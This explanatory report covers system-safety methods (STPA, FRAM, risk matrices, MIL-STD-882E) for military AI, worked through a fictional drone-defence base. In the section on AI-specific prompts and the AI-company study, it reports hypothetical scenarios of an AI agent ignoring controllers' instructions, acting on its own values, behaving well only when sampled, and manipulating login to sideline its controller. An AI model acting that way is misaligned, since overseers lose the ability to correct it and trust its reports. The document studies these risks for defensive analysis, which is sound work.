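The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an incident involving US Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. One pilot, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

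Leveson treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. A system is safe while it stays within limits called safety constraints, which people, software and rules have to enforce. A broken part can cause a loss of control, but so can a missing requirement, a late signal, or two controllers who each assume that the other is watching.

Older methods usually divide a system into parts, study each part and combine the results. This works well for finding an aircraft's weight, because a wheel weighs the same on or off the aircraft, but it works poorly for assessing the aircraft's safety if the parts behave differently together or if one part's output eventually returns to it as an input.

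The premise that accidents result from failures to enforce constraints is close to a definition. Almost any accident counts as such a failure, so no accident could prove the premise wrong. Its value depends on whether analysts who start from it find dangers that others miss.

*Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) applies the premise to military AI. In one example, software that combines intelligence labels an ambiguous signal as hostile movement. The label appears on displays at several levels of command, and officers at every level start from it. Because these officers do not check the signal independently, analysts have a practical reason to include shared displays in the model. The argument is conceptual and has no data behind it.

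### Losses and hazards

In the first step of STPA, the people with a stake in the system name the losses they will not accept. For the fictional air base, these could be:

- **L-1:** friendly or civilian people die.
- **L-2:** a drone destroys aircraft, fuel or other property on the base.
- **L-3:** the base can no longer fly its missions.

The analysts then name the hazards, stated for the system as a whole:

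- **H-1:** a countdown is running that the responsible people cannot stop in time (L-1, L-3).
- **H-2:** a hostile drone comes within reach of the base and the system does not engage it (L-1, L-2, L-3).
- **H-3:** an interceptor flies through airspace that friendly or civilian aircraft are using (L-1, L-3).

A distracted operator and a corroded connector are not on the list of hazards because they are causes. Naming causes this early would narrow the search to the ones people already have in mind. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

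Inverting each hazard gives a constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the responsible people must be able to stop every countdown until launch. A further constraint is that if nobody can stop a countdown, the system must detect this and prevent or limit the harm. Neither constraint specifies a method, because writing "the launcher must cancel the countdown" at this point would rule out a second data link before anyone had considered it.

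### Commands and feedback at the air base

The second step is to draw the control structure, with authority running down the page and feedback running up. Each controller, whether a person or a machine, has rules for choosing commands and a *process model*, its picture of whatever it controls. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, and a launcher's may be a few stored values.

The air base has four controllers:

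| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Gap in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base commander** | Tells the operator when automatic fire is on, and in which sector | The operator's reports | No count of shots that went ahead without a completed check |
| **Operator** | Sends the launcher a veto, or switches it off | Tracks, labels and countdowns on the console | No confirmation that a veto has arrived |
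| **AI software** | Tells the launcher to start a countdown on a track | Radar and camera data | No signal that the operator has vetoed a track |
| **Launcher** | Launches the interceptor | The interceptor's readiness and the state of the link | No rule for a lost link |

Drawing the structure can expose a flaw before the detailed analysis begins. Here the operator and the software both command the launcher, and neither commands the other. This lets the operator stop a shot without going through the software, but it also allows conflicting commands. Suppose the operator vetoes a shot at a helicopter, which then passes behind a hangar. When the helicopter reappears, the software has no record of the veto, so it assigns a new track number and starts a new countdown, while the operator believes that the helicopter is safe.

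An arrow in the diagram means only that someone can send a command. The remaining steps examine how sending, receiving or obeying it could go wrong.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

An *unsafe control action* is a command that creates a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or applies it for too long or too short a time. In the third step, analysts go through every command and ask when each of these would be dangerous:

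| Command | Withholding it | Giving it | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commander turns on automatic fire** | A raid arrives that is too fast for individual approvals (H-2) | Civilian flights are using the sector (H-3) | The tower has not yet cleared the sector (H-3) | It stays on after the raid, when rescue flights resume (H-3) |
| **Operator vetoes a shot** | The track is a friendly aircraft (H-3) | The track is an attacking drone (H-2) | The veto reaches the launcher after launch (H-3) | Does not apply |
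| **AI starts a countdown** | A drone is heading for the fuel store (H-2) | The track is a helicopter that the operator has already vetoed (H-3) | Six countdowns start together (H-1) | Does not apply |
| **Launcher fires** | The countdown on an attacking drone has ended (H-2) | A veto has already arrived (H-3) | The countdown has not ended (H-1) | Does not apply |

Duration matters only for commands that stay in force, such as the commander's. A veto is a single event.

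Each entry has to include the circumstances that make the command dangerous. "The operator vetoes a shot" cannot be classed as safe or unsafe unless the entry states what the track is. The entry must also describe the actual circumstances rather than the operator's beliefs about them. "The operator withholds the veto, believing that the helicopter is a drone" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes and could lead analysts to overlook the others.

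Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete. This completeness covers the ways a command can be wrong, but not the circumstances that make it wrong. A team that doesn't know about rescue flights will fill in all 16 cells and still miss the danger to them.

### A late veto and its causes

In the fourth step, the least mechanical part of the method, analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a safe command might have no effect. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal approach, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Analysts answer four questions about where in the control loop the problem is. The following answers are for a veto that takes effect too late to save a friendly aircraft.

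The operator could act too late despite correct feedback if six tracks are open and the operator checks the friendly aircraft last. The same could happen if the commander's rules require a call to the control tower before any veto.

A model of the control structure can help analysts check whether feedback to the operator could be wrong or late. Suppose a launcher fires at the end of a countdown unless the operator vetoes it, and signals between the launcher and the operator's console take half a second in each direction. The console then shows the countdown half a second late. If the operator presses the veto when the screen shows 0.7 seconds left, the launcher has only 0.2 seconds left, and the veto arrives 0.3 seconds after launch. Any veto sent during the last second on the screen arrives too late, even though the screen still shows time remaining.

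*Could a timely veto fail to reach the launcher?* It could if the link drops, or if other data hold it up.

The launcher could receive the veto in time and still fire if the interceptor has a point of no return. Suppose its battery starts one second before launch and nobody can stop the sequence after that.

The last two questions concern vetoes that the operator sent correctly, so an analysis confined to operator error would miss them.

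Together, the answers change the time budget when *k* countdowns start at once. The operator still needs one second to notice the alarm and four for each check. The link adds one second in total and the point of no return adds another, so the countdown has to last at least 4*k* + 3 seconds. Two tracks need 11 seconds, which fits into the present 12, but three need 15 and six need 27.

The constraint is better applied to the system than to the operator: "The launcher must not pass the point of no return on any track until the operator has had time to check that track and a veto has had time to arrive." Engineers can test this constraint, and the present design does not meet it. The simplest way to write a constraint is to invert the unsafe action, which would give "The operator must send the veto before the last second of the countdown." No operator could comply with that with six tracks open,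 so it would mainly help to decide whom to blame.

The system must satisfy both this constraint and the one for H-2. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 360 metres in 12 seconds and 810 metres in 27, so a longer countdown is safe for the base only if the radar detects drones earlier. Analysts can use STPA to identify this conflict, but not to decide which risk the base should accept.

### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

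On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft, who were responsible for controlling flights in the area, had been in contact with the helicopters but did not warn the fighters.

In 2002, Leveson, Allen and Storey analysed the accident using the model of control that underlies STPA. They examined each controller in the control structure, from the pilots up to the joint command, to find out which constraints the controller was supposed to enforce, what the controller believed, and why the controller's decisions had seemed reasonable.

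The fighter pilots believed no friendly aircraft could be in the zone yet, because the rules required fighters to sweep it first. In practice, the Army's helicopters often entered earlier. The helicopters were using the wrong identification code, because their crews did not know the zone had a separate one, and were on a different radio frequency from the fighters. On the AWACS aircraft, one controller handled flights on their way to the zone and another handled flights inside it, and neither clearly took charge of the helicopters.

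The Army and the Air Force had each adapted their procedures to their own work, and for nearly three years the mismatch had caused no such accident. A table of failure modes for the F-15 or the Black Hawk would have revealed little of this problem, because it arose from what each group believed about the other.

Leveson and colleagues already knew the outcome of the accident. Their analysis shows that the model can organise the causes of a known accident, but it does not show whether analysts in 1993 would have picked out these mismatches from the many harmless ones. It does show a weakness in the four-controller diagram of the air base, which omits the control tower and the helicopter crews. The base has a similar mismatch if the crews believe that automatic fire is always off during rescue flights and the commander believes that the tower will always call first.

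### AI-specific prompts

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Steve Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) offers prompts to help with the fourth step of STPA. Barrett and colleagues took a simple control loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and asked how the AI could cause trouble at each point. The prompts can help a safety engineer who has never worked with AI, and who may not think of a model that behaves well only when someone is checking it.

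The first prompts concern the rules people use to choose commands. The AI may act faster than its controllers can respond, or they may depend on it so heavily that they will not switch it off when they should. At the air base, a commander might leave a faulty system running because the base has no other defence against drones.

Other prompts concern the controllers' beliefs. Controllers may overestimate or underestimate the AI's abilities. Conditions may have changed unnoticed since its training. Tests may have failed to distinguish the goal its designers wanted from the one it learned. For instance, if every drone in the trials flew low, a classifier that had learned to recognise low flight would pass as a drone detector.

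The prompts for the system under control cover an AI that pursues only some of the intended goals, ranks them differently from its designers, or has other goals altogether. Such an AI may follow commands only when they suit its goals. The prompts for the signals in both directions include delays, misleading reports, and an AI that manipulates the login process so that it can treat its real controller as an impostor.

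Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor suspects' chats and flag plans for bombings. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. Human controllers check samples of the flagged and unflagged chats and can change the agent's instructions.

In one scenario, the controllers tell the agent always to flag a particular term. The agent works out that this would swamp the staff who screen the flags, so it ignores the instruction. The controllers notice the missing flags and force it to comply, which makes a real threat harder to find. In another scenario, the agent withholds flags because its training taught it to value privacy highly. The controllers see missing flags in both scenarios but should overrule the agent only in the second, and they could not tell the two cases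 apart from sampled chats alone. In a third scenario, the agent predicts which chats the controllers will sample and behaves well only in those, so the controllers would see nothing wrong.

The team found the prompts straightforward to apply, but it was testing its own framework on a fictional agency and did not compare the results with those of another method. It does not claim that the framework is the best available.

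The omissions matter more for defence. The prompts cover only systems in operation, and they leave out interactions between AI agents, management and regulation above the human controllers, and malicious people. They also leave out AI that helps a human controller decide, such as decision support software, and AI that acts as a controller itself, such as the air base's software, which commands a launcher. An analyst could use the prompts to study how the base commander supervises the whole system, but would need further prompts to study the software's command over the launcher and an enemy with a jammer.

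### Control that erodes through ordinary work

Analysts use STPA to find commands that are wrong in particular circumstances. Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), published in book form in 2012, starts from the observation that people never do a job exactly the same way twice. They take shortcuts, wait for one another and adjust to shortages. Most of this variation is harmless or useful, but several small variations can combine into a large effect, which Hollnagel compares to resonance.

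Analysts first list the functions, which are the activities that make up the work, and describe each by up to six aspects. For "check a track" at the air base, they might be:

- **Input:** a new countdown appears.
- **Output:** the operator vetoes the shot or lets it go ahead.
- **Precondition:** the operator has had a briefing on the night's flights.
- **Resource:** attention, and a working camera.
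- **Control:** the commander's rules.
- **Time:** the 12-second countdown.

The analysts then connect the functions. For example, the output of "brief the operator" is the precondition for "check a track". Next, they ask how much each output normally varies and what happens when several vary at once.

With two tracks open, the operator in the earlier calculation needs 11 of the 12 seconds. Suppose that noticing the alarm can take two seconds instead of one, each check can take five seconds instead of four, and the link delay can be half a second longer in total. None of these changes would be called a failure, but together they raise the total to 14.5 seconds, so the second veto arrives too late. Even if only the checks slowed down, to 4.5 seconds each, they would use up the entire margin.

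The same thing can happen over months. As the classifier improves, the base lengthens the operator's shifts. The training officer drops a refresher course because nobody has vetoed a shot since spring, and the tower stops announcing routine flights. Each decision would be reasonable if the other safeguards had stayed the same. Before the Black Hawk accident, each service had similarly adjusted its procedures without knowing how the other had changed.

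### Three methods applied to an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods of this kind to a generic AI company whose own AI agent writes and changes its code. They based the company on public documents from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumed that it already had monitoring, human code review and restricted access.

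The team used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to examine the company's overall plan for control. The method takes a *concept of operations*, a document that describes how people intend to run a system, and checks whether every control loop in it is complete. AI companies do not publish such documents, so the team compiled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. The resulting model of the control structure had 21 rows, in which the team found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

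Four commands, including the command to pause or restrict a model, had no named person or team to give them. Several controls enforced rules on access and permitted actions, but the documents named nobody to write and update those rules. A named officer could authorise deployment before a full audit, but no named officer had the power to cut deployment back. These gaps are in the companies' published documents, and internal documents may fill some of them, so the figure of 50 partly reflects what the companies have not made public.

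The team used STPA to model three controllers: the safety staff, the software engineers and the AI agent. In one unsafe action, which closely resembles the late veto, the safety staff shut down the agent after it has produced harmful output, either because the decision procedure is slow or because the warning reaches them late.

The FRAM model had six functions and produced four patterns in which control could erode without any single failure. The defence counterparts in this table are illustrations:

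| Pattern | At the AI company | A possible defence counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlated drift** | The same policies shape every safeguard, so pressure to work faster loosens them all together | A busy headquarters shortens target reviews and training in the same month |
| **Model swap** | A new model arrives overnight, but the monitors still suit the old one | An update changes which helicopters the classifier confuses with drones |
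| **Saturation** | The agent's own code gradually becomes the standard for judging its work | Analysts use old AI labels as the reference for new ones |
| **Anchored review** | Reviewers read the agent's explanation before they have judged its code | An officer reads the software's reasons for a target before looking at the image |

The STECA work should apply fairly well to defence. Armed forces usually write a concept of operations, so their analysts would not have to reconstruct one from public statements. They could also look for the missing power to cut back deployment at a base where one officer can turn on automatic fire and nobody knows who may turn it off.

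FRAM is harder to apply to defence systems. It assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, whereas an enemy deliberately creates the worst combination of conditions. It also normally assumes that machines vary little, an assumption Carlucci and colleagues had to drop for an AI agent. FRAM depends on watching how people actually work, but the team had only documents, so the four patterns they found are hypotheses. A military analyst could test them by sitting beside operators for a few weeks.

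### Use by the US military

Leveson has reported that an early application of STPA to the US ballistic missile defence system found so many ways to launch an interceptor by mistake that deployment was delayed by six months while engineers fixed them.

More recently, the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has turned to STPA for AI mission software. The office assesses whether equipment is safe for soldiers before its release. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel expects the office to receive systems ranging from simple assistance to AI decisions that a person can override. The air base's software would be at the upper end of that range.

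The office applied STPA to "launched effects", drones that crews release from other aircraft, as part of the Army's plans for future helicopters. The stakeholders included commanders, aircrew, maintenance staff, ground troops, pilot instructors and noncombatants. Including noncombatants makes harm to civilians one of the losses from the start, instead of leaving it to a later legal review. The analysis found missing interfaces (connections the system needed but the design lacked) and produced test cases that several disciplines could share. Mutuel gives no count of either, so it is hard to judge how much the method added.

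The main practical lesson was that the team needs a trained facilitator, people from operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and members willing to question their own assumptions. Mutuel describes such analysis as an approach "but not a complete solution" for AI systems whose use is uncertain or likely to change.

### Comparisons with failure mode analysis

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took much less time. They developed the method, so they have an interest in the result.

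One of the comparisons most favourable to STPA comes from Balgos, who applied it to a medical blood analyser for a 2012 thesis at Leveson's university. An earlier failure mode analysis had taken a team months and listed 75 scenarios. Balgos found 175 in about two weeks, including causes of a fault that had led to a recall. But the result comes from a single analyst, and the number of scenarios depends on how finely the analyst divides them.

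*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a more controlled test with 21 students in three groups of seven. The students applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of causes, to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They identified a larger number of distinct safety requirements with STPA than with the other two methods, and found all three about equally easy to use. However, STPA took them longer, which contradicts the claim that it saves time, at least for people new to it.

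*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found much less difference. The team studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. An earlier STPA of this system had identified 14 inadequate commands or events, and the team's FMEA gave similar results. Knowledge from the STPA may have helped with the FMEA. The team also used a broad form of FMEA that gave each component a function and covered software defects, so the result supports listing functions as well as parts.

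*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that, for systems with a lot of interacting software, STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail.

On balance, the studies suggest that STPA yields more software and interaction requirements than FMEA, though a good FMEA can narrow the gap. None of the systems in the Balgos, Stuttgart student or collision-braking studies used the kind of AI that now supports targeting. The studies also counted what analysts wrote down, not accidents prevented. The base-defence example is similarly mixed. The late veto was already in the previous section's table of exchanges, but the control structure added the helicopter with a new track number and the commander who leaves automatic fire on.

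### Labour, disagreement and the missing ranking

STPA can produce a lot of documentation. The table for the air base has 13 unsafe actions for only four commands. If each of the four questions about the control loop yields two causes per action, the team has to write 104 scenarios, which takes 26 hours at 15 minutes each. A system with 60 commands and the same proportions would have 1,560 scenarios and take 390 hours.

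Analysts can reduce the work by starting with a coarse diagram and adding detail only where it matters. They can also use AI. Carlucci and colleagues had one language model generate candidate scenarios for each unsafe action and another group them into types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. The risk is greater if the model generating the scenarios is related to the model under analysis, since both may have the same blind spots.

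Different analysts will also produce different results. They have to decide where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which losses matter, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that another team could reasonably have drawn another structure. In their view, the method makes such judgements open to inspection but does not remove them. Leveson and Thomas are less worried about an analyst drawing a command as feedback. The analyst will miss the command in the third step, but should find the same problem in the fourth when asking what happens if that feedback is late. This check does not help if the analyst has left out a controller altogether, such as the control tower.

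Finally, STPA does not measure likelihood. It is a worst-case method, so an unsafe action belongs on the list even if a safeguard exists or the circumstances are rare. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they lead to. This hardly helps at the air base, because every unsafe action in the table could kill someone. In its STPA guide, VTT, a Finnish research organisation, treats setting priorities as an extension to the method. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their results, because they had no data on how often the problems occur and thought that estimates would look more solid than they were. Without some further method, the air base's team has a list that does not distinguish between a link failure that may happen every week and a change in a helicopter's track number that may happen once in ten years.

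## Ranking the possible failures

A team that finds a hundred ways to lose control of a system can usually fix only some of them, so it needs to rank them. Most ranking methods use two or three properties of each failure: how severe its effect would be, how likely it is, and how likely someone is to notice and correct it before the effect becomes irreversible. An alarm that sounds after the interceptor has launched should not count toward the third property.

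### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid that combines severity and likelihood into a single rating. The best-known military example is in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a US standard usually cited by its number, MIL-STD-882E. A loss is *catastrophic* if it could kill or permanently disable someone or cost at least $10 million. A *critical* loss could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million, and the two lower categories cover lesser injuries and costs. The standard combines these with five levels of probability:

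| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist. A team cannot assign it on the basis of training, warnings or doctrine.

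Earlier analysis of the fictional air base identified three possible failures: a veto that arrives too late, high confidence in a wrong label, and a link that drops during a countdown. Each could kill a helicopter crew, so all three are catastrophic. If the team judges the late veto probable, the wrong label occasional and the dropped link remote, their ratings are High, High and Serious. The matrix puts the dropped link below the other two, but it doesn't rank the late veto against the wrong label. It also has only one category for death, so a failure that kills one person gets the same severity as one that kills 290.

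### Risk priority numbers

Teams that use FMEA often calculate a *risk priority number* instead. They score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. A detection score of 1 means that someone will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means that almost nobody will. These are illustrative scores for the air base, with a minor failure added for comparison:

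| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto arrives too late | 9 | 6 | 7 | 378 |
| High confidence in a wrong label | 9 | 4 | 9 | 324 |
| Link drops during a countdown | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| System wastes an interceptor on a bird | 3 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

The last two failures tie at 90, although one could kill a helicopter crew and the other loses the base an interceptor. Anyone who sees only the final column will treat them as equally urgent. Teams can avoid this by keeping the individual scores visible and reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, even if the product of its three scores is low.

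The detection score for the dropped link is also questionable. The console would show the loss almost at once, which suggests a score of 1 and a product of 18. But the operator could do nothing about it, which suggests a score of 10 and a product of 180. A team that settles on 5 has averaged the answers to two different questions. To analyse human control, it should score the chance of correcting the failure in time, which requires more than noticing it.

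Multiplying the scores is also a problem because they are ranks, not quantities. An occurrence score of 6 doesn't mean that a failure happens twice as often as one with a score of 3. If each extra point of severity means ten times as much harm, and each extra point of occurrence means ten times as many failures, then a failure scored 9 for severity and 2 for occurrence carries ten times the expected harm of one scored 5 for both. But the products are 18 and 25, so the smaller risk is ranked first.

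### Cox's criticism and the defence

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2008 that risk matrices have similar flaws. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells his example of two fuel leaks, rated under an older edition of the US standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but each one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first leak rates Medium and the second rates High. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

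The current table allows much larger reversals. In the standard's example ranges, "remote" covers probabilities from one in a million to just under one in a thousand. A $10 million loss with a probability of one in a million has an expected cost of $10 and rates Serious. A $9.9 million loss with a probability of nine in ten thousand has an expected cost of $8,910 but rates only Medium.

Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. In an extract reprinted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when the more severe risks are also more likely, but says they can be "worse than useless" when the severe risks are rare. Many losses of control fit the second description, since minor confusion over a label may happen every night, while a shot at a helicopter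 may happen once in ten years.

Defenders of risk matrices reply that this criticism applies only to bad ones. Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, objects that Cox's paper defines consequences in only one table, which is poor, and never properly defines likelihood. *Developing and Using Risk Matrices* (2005), which draws on defence industry experience, similarly attributes much of the confusion to people building or using matrices incorrectly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices for the modest purpose of bringing the main risks to senior managers without swamping them in detail.

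Better definitions help, but they don't remove the reversals. The US standard defines its categories in dollars and its example probabilities in numbers, but the $10 risk still outranks the $8,910 one. A commander may also care more about one disaster than about many small losses with the same total cost, so expected cost isn't the only reasonable measure. A matrix is good enough to separate the air base's dangerous failures from its nuisances, but it is a poor way to decide which of two dangerous failures to fix first.

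### How the US standard rates software

The current revision of the standard is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the change added measures on civilian harm, and that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group was considering a further revision, 882F. According to Mutuel, AI is one of the subjects planned for 882F.

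The standard does not use the ordinary matrix alone for software, because nobody can estimate the failure probability of a new software function from historical data. Engineers instead combine the severity of the hazard with the amount of control the software has over it. The result is a *software criticality index* from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum analysis and testing. This is what a catastrophic hazard requires:

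| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Autonomous** | Controls hazardous equipment, with no possibility of a planned intervention | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| **2. Semi-autonomous** | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays a warning on which an operator must act at once | 1 | As above |
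| **3. Redundant fault tolerant** | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | As above, without the code analysis |
| **4. Influential** | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| **5. No safety impact** | Has no control over hazards and provides no safety information | 5 | None |

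For less severe hazards, the index is usually higher and less work is required. If a project skips the required work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The index determines how thoroughly engineers must look for risk and does not measure the risk itself.

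The air base's software is arguably in category 2 when one track is open and closer to category 1 when six are open, but the index is 1 in both cases. If the base changes the setting so that the system fires only after approval, its engineers could argue for category 3, and code analysis would no longer be compulsory. If the software only recommends targets and a separate console controls the launcher, they could argue for category 4, and neither code analysis nor design analysis would be compulsory. Neither change would affect the classifier's tendency to mistake helicopters for drones.

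### Whether advice deserves a lower rating

Nagy and Miller described a loophole in the Navy's rules. Adding a person to check the software lowers the software's rating, even though the risk being assessed is that this check will fail.

The standard gives some protection against this mistake. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and an operator who sees only the software's own display is hardly independent of it, so a strict assessor could refuse to put the air base's approval version in that category. The definition of category 4, "influential", is weaker. It depends on whether the operator has to act to avoid an accident, which makes sense for a warning light that someone might ignore. With a targeting recommendation, the accident happens when an officer approves a bad target. Nobody dies if the officer does nothing, so the software can meet the definition of "influential"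 and still cause a wrongful strike.

The size of the error depends on how good the check is. If the classifier and the operator each mislabelled one track in 50, independently of each other, both would be wrong on one track in 2,500. With the busy operator described earlier, both were wrong on one in 75, about 33 times as often.

A lower rating is still reasonable for some advisory tools. An analyst who has a day to compare a recommendation with separate satellite images reduces the risk, and testing every advisory tool as thoroughly as a weapon would leave less time for testing the weapons. But a project has to justify the lower rating with evidence about the human check. A sensible rule is to rate the software as though the person approves everything, and to lower the rating only after trials with realistic workloads and deliberate errors show how many errors people catch.

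Mutuel's office in the US Army is already adapting its software criteria to AI. These criteria cover the software's control authority, the severity of effects and the required testing effort. The office's briefing does not set out the new criteria, so it is unclear whether they will require evidence of this kind.

### Ranking schemes for military AI

Other specialists have designed schemes that rank whole military systems, mainly to help states decide which ones need the strictest rules. Panwar (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a volume edited by Schraagen, proposes five levels of risk. A weapon's level depends on five factors:

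- whether its sensing, deciding and firing happen on one platform, across a network or in a swarm
- how autonomous it is, and whether it goes on learning after deployment
- whether it targets equipment or people
- whether it can also attack or is purely defensive
- whether it is nuclear

These factors allow 108 combinations, which Panwar reduces to ten classes of weapon. Two classes of decision support system fill the bottom two levels.

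Shanahan, in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, published on the international law site Opinio Juris, builds on this model. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. This version adds whether the effects are reversible, and it also takes account of the system's reliability and explainability, the urgency of the mission and the cost of not using the system. The levels are nearly the same:

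| Level | Example from Panwar | Example from Shanahan |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Unacceptable or excessive** | A fully autonomous nuclear weapon | AI that replaces human judgement in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon |
| **2. High** | Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone | A self-contained, fully autonomous lethal weapon |
| **3. Medium** | Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence | A purely defensive autonomous system |
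| **4. Critical decision support** | Software that suggests attack options | Generative AI that plans attacks |
| **5. Other decision support** | Logistics software | Personnel or finance software |

Panwar classes a weapon that a person only supervises as fully autonomous, because supervision is so difficult in a fast and unpredictable battle. This choice suits the analysis of human control very well. Under this rule, the veto in the air base system does not lower its risk rating, but the rating still drops to medium because the system is purely defensive. Panwar reasons that defensive weapons mostly operate over a country's own territory and are unlikely to cause unintended harm there. The Patriot shootings are strong evidence against this, since the aircraft near a defensive weapon are often friendly.

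Both schemes also rank every decision support system below every weapon. Panwar recognises automation bias at level 4 and suggests explainable AI and training to counter it, and Shanahan still wants thorough testing of decision support systems. But software that proposes a thousand targets in a day would rank below a launcher that can fire eight interceptors. Both rankings rest on the same assumption about human checking as the US standard, applied to whole systems.

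Panwar tested the model by classifying more than 25 existing weapons and seven generic ones, using public information and some assumptions. The exercise shows that people can place weapons in the classes, but not that weapons in higher classes cause more harm. Panwar also points out that outsiders usually can't observe how autonomous a weapon is, and that its owner may be able to change its autonomy in software, so a weapon could move up a level quickly without any visible change.

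Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pay much more attention to where and how a weapon is used. They adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that breaks risk into four factors. At the air base, the *hazard* would include the classifier and the warhead, and the *exposure* would be everyone within reach of an interceptor. *Vulnerability* covers whatever makes those people easier to harm, such as a helicopter with a broken transponder. The *response* is the set of protections, such as a remote shutdown or a limit on operating hours. The same launcher could therefore be rated a higher risk beside a hospital's landing pad than in an empty desert, whereas in Panwar's scheme it would be medium risk in both places.

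Blanchard and colleagues then combine five levels of severity with five bands of likelihood to give a rating of negligible, low, high or extreme. Each likelihood band is 20 percentage points wide, which is far too coarse for weapons. A system with a one-in-six chance of shooting down a helicopter would rate "low" even at the highest severity. They offer the matrix only as a starting point and mention continuous scales as a possible improvement.

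Their more useful idea is to adjust the likelihood for the strength of the evidence behind it. In their example, a team puts a targeting error in the lowest probability band on weak evidence, and an enemy attack on the software one band higher on strong evidence. The two may then deserve the same rating. This stops a team from getting a good rating by knowing very little about its system.

They also separate the size of a risk from a community's willingness to take it. They suggest weighing how far a weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, against the importance of what the weapon would achieve. One way to do this is a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

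*W* = (*I* × *w*₁) / (*C* × *w*₂)

Here *I* is the degree of interference with the principle, *C* is the importance of the competing interest, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the general weights of the principle and the interest. A high result favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers in the formula because none are agreed on and any choice could look arbitrary. For now, the formula shows what states would have to argue about, but it can't be used to rank two weapons.

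### Why likelihood is hard to estimate

Armed forces have few accidents from which to estimate failure rates, and trials only partly make up for this. If a system goes through *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So 300 simulated raids without a wrong shot are compatible with one wrong shot in every 100 raids. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, roughly what the US standard means by "improbable", would take three million raids without a failure.

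The software may also change before the trials are finished. If engineers retrain the classifier, the earlier results come from a different system, and the team has to decide how many of them still apply to the new one.

The air base's peacetime count of dropped links would be irrelevant if an enemy jammed the signal. Analysts can consider separately whether an enemy would try jamming, whether it has the means, and whether the attempt would work. Trials can test only the last of these, so intelligence staff have to estimate the other two.

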